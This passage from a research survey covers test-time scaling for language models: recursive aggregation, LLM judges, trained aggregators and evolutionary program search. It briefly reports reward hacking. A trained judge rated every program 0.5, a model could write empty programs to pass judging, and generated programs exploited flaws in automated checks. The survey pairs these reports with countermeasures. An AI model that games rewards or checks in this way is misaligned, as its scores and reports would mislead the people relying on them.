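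Selection also falls further behind pass@N as the pool grows. Buvanesh and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 problems from the same benchmark. When they enlarged the pool from 8 to 128 candidates, the gap between accuracy and pass@N grew from about 5 points to 11 for V1 and from about 12 to 26 for RSA. Since RSA's accuracy fell by 6 points, pass@N must have risen by about 8 points and V1's accuracy by only about 2.

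A selector may score low because it does harm, or because it is cautious and does little harm but misses many correct candidates. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) separates these cases by splitting a selector's net gain on a fixed pool into four parts: how much there is to recover, how often the selector has a usable signal, how good its choices are when it does, and how much harm it causes.

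### SCORPIO: rating random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues' own method, Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions (SCORPIO), is simpler than a tournament:

1. Shuffle the N candidates and divide them into groups of K, usually four.
2. Show the model each group and ask it to compare the candidates and rate each from 1 to 10.
3. Repeat with new random groups, M times in all.
4. Average each candidate's M ratings and pick the highest.

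This takes MN/K calls, so one round of ratings for 128 candidates takes 32.

Joint rating can expose errors that the model misses when it rates a candidate alone. For the HMMT problem with the correct answer 1/576, the researchers had GPT-OSS-20B rate a candidate that answered 576, 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. Alone, the candidate got 10 out of 10 in 19 ratings. In groups, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17. When another candidate in the group answered 1/576, the model checked whether the three numbers really had to exceed 1 and found that they didn't.

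That check was easy to trigger because 45 of the 128 candidates were correct, so a random group containing this wrong candidate also contains a correct one about 73% of the time. If only one candidate were correct, the figure would be 2.4%. Most wrong candidates would then be rated only alongside other wrong ones, perhaps with the same mistake, and could keep their high ratings. Joint rating may therefore help least when correct answers are rarest.

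With 128 candidates, SCORPIO's best accuracy on HMMT and puzzle games was 2–7 points higher than the strongest alternative's, which was either V1 or repeated single ratings. All three methods reached similar accuracy on LiveCodeBench. Groups of eight produced more consistent mistakes on code than smaller groups did, so larger groups weren't always better.

The two teams disagree about tournaments. Singh and colleagues found that V1 reached 76.3% on LiveCodeBench-v6, compared with 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave more repeatable rankings and similar or lower overall error. The first test used 16 candidates and the second used 128, which may matter. But V1 made fewer consistent mistakes on LiveCodeBench in the second study, so its advantage there could be real.

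SCORPIO can also rate unfinished solutions. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B stopped after every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, and dropped the lowest-rated quarter of its attempts. The researchers compared this with a method that drops attempts based on the model's token probabilities, the same kind of signal that Maheswaran and colleagues used for routing. The two methods did about as well on AIME 2024, but SCORPIO's best accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 10 points higher than any alternative's. Token probabilities may be enough when the model is already good at a task, and using them takes almost no extra computation.

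### Why more judging stops helping

Repeating the ratings removes random error but not consistent error. Buvanesh and colleagues separate the two by looking at pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. Let Z be 1 if the wrong candidate scores at least as high as the correct one, and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that Z is 1. Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so

$$p = \mathbb{E}[Z^2] = (\mathbb{E}[Z])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z) = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

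The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging both over all such pairs splits the total ranking error into the same two parts.

Suppose the judge ranks the wrong candidate higher 30% of the time in each of three pairs and 90% of the time in a fourth.

| | p in the first three pairs | p in the fourth | Average error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
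| One round of ratings | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Very many rounds, averaged | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first three pairs, the correct candidate has the higher average rating, so averaging enough ratings puts it first. In the fourth pair, the wrong candidate has the higher average rating, so further rounds make the mistake certain. The squared bias falls slightly at first because, with few ratings, it also includes some of the random error from the first three pairs.

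The measurements followed this pattern for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, code and puzzles. When the number of rating rounds increased from 10 to 20, the variance fell by 19–28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds.

The high percentage is less informative than it seems, because with enough averaging nearly every pair ends up in a fixed order. Almost any judge's remaining error will then be bias, even if that error is tiny. The more important result is that SCORPIO levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128, averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

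A stronger model had the same difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then rated summaries of them. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. A summary can leave out the detail that separates a working attempt from a failed one, so better inputs might close part of this gap.

### Filtering the pool between rounds

Buvanesh and colleagues then used SCORPIO inside RSA. After each round, GPT-OSS-20B rated the whole pool, and only the top half could appear in the next round's groups. With this filtering, larger pools improved accuracy on LiveCodeBench instead of lowering it. The researchers reported an overall gain of 11 points from filtering.

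On problem 120, where failed tool calls had spread through the large pools, the filter reduced them to nearly zero and raised final accuracy from 40% to 87%. This is an easy case for a judge, because a reply without a complete program is plainly wrong. The improvement on this problem adds only about 0.4 points to the benchmark score, so the filter must have helped on many other problems too.

Singh and colleagues tried a gentler version on AIME 2025. They ran RSA with 16 candidates and groups of four, and after every second round they kept the eight candidates with the best pairwise ratings. Accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Plain RSA took longer to reach a similar result.

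When the filter used single ratings instead, the run improved more slowly than plain RSA over the same time. Part of the delay comes from the time spent on rating. Single ratings also separate candidates poorly, so a filter that uses them to discard half the pool can easily do more harm than good.

These experiments report accuracy, which can rise even as pass@N falls. Someone who plans to run tests on the final pool should therefore check pass@N before adding a filter.

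### Using a different model as judge

If the remaining error comes from mistakes that the judge makes consistently, a different model might avoid some of them. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues had other models rate candidates from Qwen3.5-4B. On HMMT, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge cut the ranking error from 0.17 to 0.07 and raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 67.6% to 75.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%.

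GPT-OSS-20B is also a more capable model, and Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the writer, helped too, so greater ability may explain much of the improvement. The comparison with Gemma-4-E4B tests the effect of different habits more directly, because Gemma's bias on LiveCodeBench was about the same as Qwen3.5-4B's. These two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Gemma right on 7.7% of all pairs and Qwen on 6.2%. Combining them could correct some of these mistakes, but only if there is a good way to decide which judge to trust in each case.

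A similar pattern appears when a judge's ratings serve as the reward in training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on problems without answer keys. Its average accuracy on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 38.8% when it judged its own answers, to 41.9% when Qwen3-32B was the judge, and to only 35.7% when the judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from another model family. A different model used as the judge evidently also has to be good at the task.

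### Training a model to aggregate

A judge outside the aggregation step can protect correct answers, and training can make the aggregator better at recognising them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems directly, doesn't reliably do this. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way, and in four of five tests RSA did worse with the trained model than with the original.

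They blame the mismatch between training and use. Training prompts contain only a question, whereas most RSA prompts also contain four finished solutions. Training may have narrowed the first pool too, which would do further damage. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Their remedy, aggregation-aware training, changes only the training data. Half of the prompts contain just a problem. The other half also contain four solutions from the original model, in the same format as RSA's prompts, and the model earns the reward if its new answer is correct. The training set had 16,000 mathematics problems and about 12,000 puzzles.

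In RSA, the resulting model beat the ordinarily trained one on all five tests and the original on all but AIME-25. It improved considerably on LiveCodeBench although the training data contained no programming problems, so the skill seems to carry over to other tasks. But the solutions in the training prompts all came from the original model's first attempts, so training never included the more uniform groups of solutions that appear in later rounds.

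Zhao and colleagues aimed their training more directly at minority answers. Their aggregator, AggLM, is a version of Qwen3-1.7B that reads eight solutions and writes a new one. They call a set of eight hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. The training data contained every hard set and one easy set for every two hard ones.

Training on the chosen mix of hard and easy sets raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 44.9% to 50.0%. Accuracy reached only 46.1% with hard sets alone, and 46.7% with all the easy sets included, at 2.7 for each hard one. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model rarely earns a reward if it sees only hard sets, and gets too little practice at picking out correct answers that are in the minority if most sets are easy. Training on hard sets alone might also teach a model to distrust the majority even when it is right.

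The table compares ways of using eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, in percent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Best-rated solution, 72-billion-parameter reward model | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Majority voting | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| AggLM | 50.0 | 32.1 |
| Pass@8 | 61.4 | 44.3 |

On AIME, AggLM closed 56% of the gap between one solution's accuracy and pass@8, compared with 40% for voting. On HMMT it closed 43%, compared with 18%. Its advantage over voting was largest when few of the eight solutions gave the most common answer. When most of them gave the same answer, it did about as well as voting. These results come from a single round of aggregation, so they don't show how long a minority answer would last over repeated rounds.

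Trained aggregators may still work mostly by selection. Farmanfarmaian cites the error analysis of another trained aggregator, SSA, in which most correct outputs matched one of the candidates. Zhao and colleagues do give an example in which AggLM found a correct answer, 510, that none of the candidates had. Its derivation was correct, but because the candidates disagreed with it, AggLM wrote "I think the correct answer is 510, but I'm not sure" and at one point nearly switched to 508.

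### Training the first answers and the judge together

The methods above train the aggregator on a fixed supply of first answers. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to write first answers that are useful to the aggregator. The model writes several new answers from each of several groups of first answers, and only the new answers are rewarded directly. Each first answer then gets credit based on how well the groups containing it do compared with all groups for the question. If those groups succeed 60% of the time on average and all groups succeed 45% of the time, the answer gets a positive signal of 0.15. Even a wrong answer can earn this credit, which encourages the model to keep producing helpful but incomplete approaches.

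They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and compared it with one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same token budget. In RSA with pools of eight and groups of four, their model did up to 13.5% better. It also had higher pass@k, and its word choices stayed more varied during training. With majority voting, the two models were about equal, which suggests that much of the gain depends on having a model read the answers instead of counting them.

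V1 also has a training method, in which one model learns to write programs and to judge pairs of them. For each program in a pair, the model gives a rating between 0 and 1, and the correct rating is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The reward for judging is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\bigl(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\bigr)\,\bigl(1 - |v_i - y_i|\bigr)$$

where vᵢ is the model's rating and yᵢ the correct one. A rating more than 0.2 away from the correct value earns nothing. Without this cut-off, the model learned to rate everything 0.5, which guarantees half the maximum reward and gives no information.

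Singh and colleagues had to prevent a second form of cheating. When they trained the judge on pairs of wrong programs, the model could start writing empty programs, because these are easy to mark as wrong. They therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

With 16 candidates, the jointly trained model scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher on three programming benchmarks than a model trained in the same way but with single ratings. It also wrote better programs, with single-attempt accuracy 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, even though half of its training attempts went to judging. Singh and colleagues also tried training the judge on stored programs from the original model, which worked less well on all three benchmarks. The model's typical mistakes change as it learns, so a judge trained only on old mistakes may miss the new ones.

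## External checks and stored solutions

Repeated self-ratings level off below pass@N because they can draw only on the prompt and the model's weights. An external check adds information from elsewhere. Running a program on a test shows how the program behaves, regardless of the model's prediction, and the test includes a correct output that someone else worked out. A stronger model is an intermediate case because it has information the first model lacks but makes consistent mistakes of its own.

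### One correct candidate, with and without a check

Suppose that a pool of 16 contains one correct candidate, and that the aggregator writes a correct answer half the time when its group of four includes that candidate. Standard RSA replaces the whole pool, so the correct answer has about a 12% chance of disappearing in the next round. If the loop instead runs a perfect check on all 16 candidates and copies every accepted one unchanged into the next pool, the correct candidate survives every round, however badly the aggregator uses it, and pass@N can't fall.

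The check can also guide the aggregator. If the correct candidate goes into all 15 of the groups that fill the remaining places, an average of 7.5 new candidates will be correct, compared with two in standard RSA. This is unnecessary for a question with a right or wrong answer, because the run can return the accepted candidate and stop. It matters more when the check gives a numerical score, such as a program's running time, because the best candidate so far could still be improved. Keeping that candidate ensures the pool's best score never gets worse.

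When all 16 candidates are wrong, a perfect check prevents the run from returning a wrong answer, but the model still has to find a correct one.

### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks sometimes accept wrong candidates. Suppose that a check always accepts the correct candidate and accepts each of the 15 wrong ones independently with probability a. If the run returns a random accepted candidate, the chance that it is correct is

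$$\frac{1-(1-a)^{16}}{16a}$$

| Share of wrong candidates accepted | Accepted candidates, on average | Chance that a random accepted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 16 | 6% |
| 40% | 7 | 16% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 51% |
| 0% | 1 | 100% |

The middle rows are realistic for programming. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) reports that LiveCodeBench's few public tests caught about 60% of wrong programs, and that adding half of the benchmark's private tests raised this to over 90%. In practice, errors aren't independent, because near-copies of one wrong program tend to pass or fail together.

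If the loop keeps every accepted candidate, false acceptances can't remove the correct one, although they make it harder to pick out. If it keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, a program that exploits a flaw in the check can permanently replace a correct one. Such programs are more likely to appear in long runs. If 1% of new candidates exploit a flaw, the probability of at least one among 144 candidates is about 76%.

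Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, saw this kind of cheating on a problem about sums and differences of sets of integers. They made the check stricter, so that it rejects duplicates, non-integers and numbers large enough to cause overflow, among other things. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a different defence, in which a second model reviews high-scoring programs and rejects those that exploit the evaluation. This can catch tricks nobody anticipated, but it makes the evaluation depend again on a model's judgement, which has consistent errors.

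Checks can also reject good candidates. Beck and colleagues found that raising the time limit for running a program from 5 to 20 seconds improved results considerably, probably because the shorter limit had been discarding good but slow programs.

### Keeping every candidate

A run doesn't need a check to avoid losing answers. It can simply store every candidate it writes. Maheswaran and colleagues call this the "accumulate" rule, in contrast to RSA's rule of replacing the pool:

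$$\mathcal{P}^{(t)} = \mathcal{P}^{(t-1)} \cup \mathcal{R}_{\text{new}}$$

Since nothing leaves the archive, the share of questions with at least one correct stored candidate can't fall. But choosing a correct candidate becomes harder as the archive grows. After ten generations of 16 candidates each, it holds 160. If only one is correct, a random pick finds it 0.6% of the time, compared with 6% when there is one correct candidate in the first pool of 16.

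Drawing groups from the archive gives a rare answer more chances to spread. In standard RSA, a lone correct candidate appears in an average of four groups and is then discarded. With an archive, it appears in an average of four groups in the first round, two in the second and so on, or about 11 in total over nine rounds. But weak early candidates also keep returning, which slows the rise in average quality.

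A simpler option is to run RSA as usual and use the archive only for the final choice. Storing 160 texts takes very little space. If a perfectly reliable test suite checks all of them, accuracy equals the run's coverage. Without a good final check, the archive adds little, because voting or self-rating then means picking the correct answer from among many more wrong ones.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

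Systems that search for new algorithms combine checking with storage. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, established the basic method. A language model modifies existing programs, a computer runs and scores the new versions, and the system stores the best for further modification. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the method on a larger scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its evaluator as deterministic code and says the loop modifies some of the better-performing programs in the current population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only top-ranked correct programs return to the database.

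Selecting by score alone would favour whichever approach is ahead, so these systems also separate programs, for example by dividing the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. This can help a rare approach survive. In the random-copying model, an approach found in one of 16 programs eventually takes over the population with probability 1/16, and otherwise disappears. Splitting the programs into four islands of four raises its chance of taking over its own island to 1/4, so it is four times as likely to survive. Frequent exchanges reduce this advantage.

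Another way is to keep the best program of each kind, a method called MAP-Elites. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses it to search for document-retrieval algorithms. Each island has a grid that sorts programs by code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the one already there. A long, unusual program with a mediocre score can therefore survive alongside a short one with a much better score.

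AlphaEvolve's developers mention both methods but give few details, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, uses islands and grids much as RankEvolve does. It also keeps a separate archive of the top programs from all islands.

Sakana AI's system ShinkaEvolve is designed to make discoveries with fewer samples. It adapts how often it uses each of several language models (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). Beck and colleagues report that it also uses subpopulations, prompts with several parent programs, elaborate rules for choosing those parents, and a filter that rejects programs too similar to existing ones.

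| Part of the system | What it protects | What the system can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the top scores | The best programs so far | Promising approaches that start badly |
| Islands | Separate lines of development | Differences that disappear when islands exchange programs |
| Grid of program types | The best program in each occupied cell | Different ideas that fall into the same cell |
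| Novelty filter | Places that near-copies would take | Ideas that the model never proposes |

*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) combined islands with a MAP-Elites archive and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. An open model with 30 billion parameters was enough to beat AlphaEvolve's scores on two circle-packing problems, so the method doesn't require the most expensive models. These results show that the whole system works, but not how much each part contributes.

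### Is an external check necessary?

The best-known theoretical argument for verification concerns training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model to make good use of long answers. In the first, the model imitates n correct solutions from an expert. In the second, it samples n of its own answers and learns from labels marking each as correct or incorrect. The model earns one point for every token from the moment it reaches a correct solution up to a limit of H tokens, so an earlier solution earns more.

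In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable reward by an amount of order H/√n, while a simple method that uses labels falls short by at most order H/n. If the amount of training data, n, grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from imitation grows as √H and the shortfall with labels stays roughly constant, so the advantage of verification grows as √H.

The proof makes two main assumptions about the original model. Its rewards on a given problem must vary widely, for example because its correct solutions differ greatly in length. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing a solution somewhat better than its own average. The proof also assumes that the expert's solutions aren't too different from what the model might write itself. Setlur and colleagues found that common pretrained models met the first two conditions, and their experiments on mathematics agreed with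 the theory.

This doesn't prove that repeated aggregation needs an external check, because RSA neither trains the model nor imitates an expert. Setlur and colleagues also define verification broadly, including trained reward models and even a single model that alternates between writing answers and checking them. The gap grows as √H while the maximum reward grows as H, so the gap becomes a smaller share of the maximum reward as H increases.

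Maheswaran and colleagues argue that when a single model aggregates its own answers, the pool narrows without an external check. But they also report a case where a run without scores did about as well as runs with them. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Squeeze Evolve, their method for routing groups between a cheap and a strong model, reached 2.635896. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which used scores, had reached 2.635862 and 2.635982. Squeeze Evolve didn't execute the candidate programs or give the models any scores. It favoured high-confidence candidates, and confidence had some correlation with the true score.

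Two features of the experiment make the result less surprising. First, it used the accumulate rule, so good programs couldn't disappear. With 128 new candidates in each of about 50 rounds, the archive grew to roughly 6,400 programs. Second, the researchers used the true objective to make the final choice. They drew 128 programs from the final archive, again favouring high confidence, and reported the highest score in that sample. They don't report the score of a single program picked by confidence alone, which would have tested whether the method can work without an external check.

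The winning program also used the objective. It tries 320 starting layouts, picks the best six and adjusts each one 1,800 times, calculating the largest possible radii for the new positions after every adjustment. The language models had to write a good search procedure without feedback, but the procedure itself calculates the true score thousands of times when it runs. Mathematical proofs and essays have no built-in score that a program could use in this way.

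The result shows that a run does not need external scores in every round. Maheswaran and colleagues report that both the average program and the best one improved over the rounds, so confidence guided the search to some extent. When checks take a lot of time or compute, storing every program and checking a sample at the end may be a good compromise.

### Keeping only the best solution

Beck and colleagues tested the opposite approach, with a check on every candidate and almost no storage. In Hill Sampling, the model writes modified versions of the best program so far, usually 64 or 512 at a time. A computer scores them all, and the highest-scoring one replaces the current program if its score is at least as high. Accepting ties lets the program change even when its score stays the same. The method has no archive, no islands and no step that combines programs.

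The table shows its best results. Higher values are better except in the Erdős problem, where the goal is to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement.

| Problem | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.635983 | 2.635863 | 2.635983 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 |
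| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 |

The circle-packing score is the highest that Beck and colleagues found in a published paper, but it beats ThetaEvolve's by less than one part in 100 million. With a margin this small, it matters how the check treats overlapping circles. Some researchers allow tiny overlaps during the search and remove them afterwards. Two higher scores posted online failed when Beck and colleagues checked them with no overlap allowed.

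Hill Sampling took 14 rounds of 512 programs, a total of 7,168, which is close to the Squeeze Evolve run's total. It used only GPT-OSS-20B, whereas Squeeze Evolve also used the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Returning the score every round therefore seems to have made up for a weaker model, although the prompts and starting programs differed.

The researchers also tried many of the usual additions on the Erdős problem. They modified several top programs instead of one, added random or dissimilar older programs, showed the model several programs together, and let 64 subpopulations evolve separately for four steps at a time. None of these changes significantly improved the results, and most made them worse.

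*RankEvolve* claims the opposite, that always modifying the best program would quickly stall the search. Both claims may be right for different problems. With 512 attempts per round, sampling alone produces a lot of variety, and a program that already uses a good approach benefits more from many small improvements than from competition with other programs. Beck and colleagues chose the Erdős problem for these tests because it needed the fewest rounds, so an alternative approach had little time to catch up. They also used only one model for each problem in their main experiments.

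In the problem about sets, an exact score in every round didn't lead any method to the kind of set that scores best. Hill Sampling, repeated sampling from the original program and the other methods all reached the same top score, about 4% below AlphaEvolve's. The starting program searched among integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run, the researchers removed the starting program, switched to GPT-OSS-20B and added a note that the known solution is sparse, and the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

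### Convergence in the writing step

A check can only select from the programs the model writes, and those may be less varied than they look. In *Mutation Without Variation*, a workshop paper at the evolutionary computation conference GECCO, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied the writing step alone. They asked a language model to modify a small program 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid result without scoring it. The programs were written in a simple language with conditions, loops and a few actions, and controlled an agent on a grid.

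The researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its structure but not its details, so "turn left" and "move forward" both become "action". In 87% of 150 runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so more than 93% of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. Some runs ended by alternating between two programs. A traditional method that replaces random parts of the program produced an average of about 143 different skeletons from the same starting points, so the programming language allowed far more variety.

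The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the request and on the model. In 30 repeated runs, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" gave an average of 1.7 skeletons, while a request for "exploratory modifications" gave 140. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one skeleton in some runs, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. Some of the low counts are unsurprising, because a model asked for a small change should leave the structure alone. But prompts with similar meanings often gave quite different results, so a test like this is worth running before a long search.

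Because these runs had no scores, they don't show that programs converge despite external checks. Selection could make the narrowing worse by favouring one lineage, or reduce it by rewarding changes that produce new kinds of programs. Gurkan and colleagues leave this open. Variety isn't valuable in itself, and many of the randomly changed programs may have been useless.

### Stuck on one principle despite exact scores

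In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (October 2026), Ran, Jia and colleagues examined searches that did receive scores. The tasks were to design molecules, choose nodes that represent the state of a whole network, and write fast code for graphics processors. They distinguish a candidate from its principle, the design idea that a family of candidates shares. Two molecules with the same core structure, or scaffold, share a principle even if their other parts differ.

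Researchers looked for three signs of a harmful collapse: a large gap to a known better solution, a narrow set of principles among the best candidates, and a long period without progress while at least 30% of the budget remained. Of 161 runs, 55% showed all three signs, and another 23% showed the gap but weaker evidence of the other two. The researchers measured narrowness with an effective number of principles, which equals the Vendi score when candidates with the same principle count as identical and candidates with different principles count as unrelated. For example, if 49 of 50 molecules have one scaffold and one has another, the effective number is about 1.1.

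With the four main language models, the effective number of scaffolds among the 50 best molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. An ordinary measure of chemical diversity remained moderate, at 0.46 to 0.59. In the graphics code, the text likewise kept changing while nearly all the fastest programs divided the work in the same way.

Scores may contribute to the problem. The first version of a new approach is usually rough, and it competes against a version of the old approach that the model has already refined many times. In the graphics tasks, approaches whose first program beat the current best received dozens of further attempts, while those that started behind received only a handful. The approach that experts use almost always started behind. This is only a correlation, and some approaches that started badly may have deserved to be dropped. Stored advice can also narrow a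 search. In the network task, the main optimiser kept notes on what had worked, and some of these were instructions to keep a particular node in every solution.

The researchers then tried to add variety in 65 molecule runs, using a higher temperature, more proposals unrelated to existing molecules, searches of the literature and databases, or a second language model. About 74% of these runs still showed some evidence of collapse, and 54% showed all three signs. The average best score was 4.03 for the ordinary runs, 4.11 with literature search and 4.17 with two models, while the best known molecule scores 4.70. Nine of the 65 runs reached 4.3, and four of those passed 4.6, but none of the 20 ordinary runs with the four main models reached 4.3. Added variety therefore sometimes helps, but not reliably.

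Telling the models the principle behind the best molecules known, without revealing the molecules, helped some of them much more. When the researchers did this 40% of the way through, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average rose from 4.00 to 4.70 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model didn't improve. For the first two models, the main obstacle seems to have been finding the idea, since they could use it once they had it.

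Convergence was harmless on two control tasks. On a small network where the researchers could calculate the optimum exactly, average errors were within 5% of the optimum. On a simple graphics task, all 25 runs with the main optimiser produced code more than twice as fast as the expert version, and 24 of them used at most two effective approaches.

Most of these optimisers don't organise stored solutions by their underlying principle, so the study doesn't rule out that a well-designed archive would help. A grid that sorted molecules by scaffold could keep the first, weak molecule of each type until the model had time to improve it. But Ran and colleagues point out that a grid preserves only the differences it measures and only the kinds of solution the search has already found. In Beck and colleagues' problem, for example, a grid couldn't have preserved sparse sets until a model had proposed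 one.

### RSA with feedback on each candidate

A check can return written feedback as well as a score. Block and colleagues added such feedback to RSA by including comments on each candidate when they gave the model a group. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with pools of 16 candidates, groups of four, and five rounds, counting the first pool as a round. For programs, the comments gave the first failed test and its expected output. For mathematics, a stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, identified the first wrong or unjustified step without giving an answer.

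The table compares RSA with 16 separate chains of self-refinement that use the same kind of feedback. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent. MBPP+ is a set of short programming tasks, and the comparison excludes those that the model always solved on its first attempts.

| Benchmark | First pool | RSA with feedback | Separate chains with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 34.1 / 47.5 | 43.6 / 47.9 | 38.6 / 52.1 |
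| MBPP+ (hard tasks) | 40.8 / 62.3 | 72.9 / 77.7 | 64.3 / 83.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 41.4 / 67.5 | 80.7 / 85.8 | 70.3 / 87.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 29.8 / 52.5 | 68.7 / 75.0 | 55.3 / 78.3 |

With feedback, RSA's pass@16 rose on three benchmarks and stayed level on LiveCodeBench, where pass@N had fallen in the earlier experiments without feedback. Block and colleagues didn't run RSA without feedback, so this isn't a controlled comparison. As a rough comparison, in Gurung and colleagues' runs without feedback, the same model started at almost the same accuracy on LiveCodeBench and reached 39.9% after ten iterations.

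RSA, which shares answers, had the higher pass@1 on every benchmark, but the separate chains had the higher pass@16. The pass@16 gap is about one problem or less on AIME and HMMT, and about five and nine problems on the two programming benchmarks. Separate chains therefore seem better when the final program will be chosen with a complete test suite, while RSA is the better choice when the system has to pick an answer at random or by vote.

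Some of these gains depend on generous feedback. The programming tests that the model saw also counted toward the final grade, so the scores partly measure how well it can fix known failures. The mathematics reviewer is a more capable model that solves 75.8% of AIME problems by itself. With RSA, the small model scored higher, at 80.7%, so it did more than absorb the reviewer's knowledge.

Models also ignore feedback surprisingly often. In the separate chains on AIME, when the reviewer had judged an answer wrong, the model repeated it in the next round 44% of the time. Block and colleagues' own method, Bregman tilting, makes the model pay more attention. For each possible next token v, it compares the probability with feedback in the prompt to the probability when the prompt contains the same earlier attempts without the feedback:

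$$s(v) = \ln \pi_{\text{with}}(v) - \ln \pi_{\text{without}}(v)$$

The simplest version multiplies the first probability by e^{s(v)} and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and feedback raises the probability of one from 20% to 40%, tilting raises it further, to 64%. A second version limits the effect on tokens that the model considers unlikely, where the comparison may be less reliable. This version halved the rate of repeated wrong answers to 22%, and in RSA on LiveCodeBench it raised pass@1 from 43.6% to 47.0% and pass@16 from 47.9% to 51.5%. Generating each token took about 11% longer with one chain and 34% longer with eight in parallel.

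Even in these runs, RSA discarded the whole pool after each round, including programs that had passed every visible test. Copying those programs into the next pool would need no further model calls and would stop RSA from losing any fully correct program, since a fully correct program also passes the visible tests.
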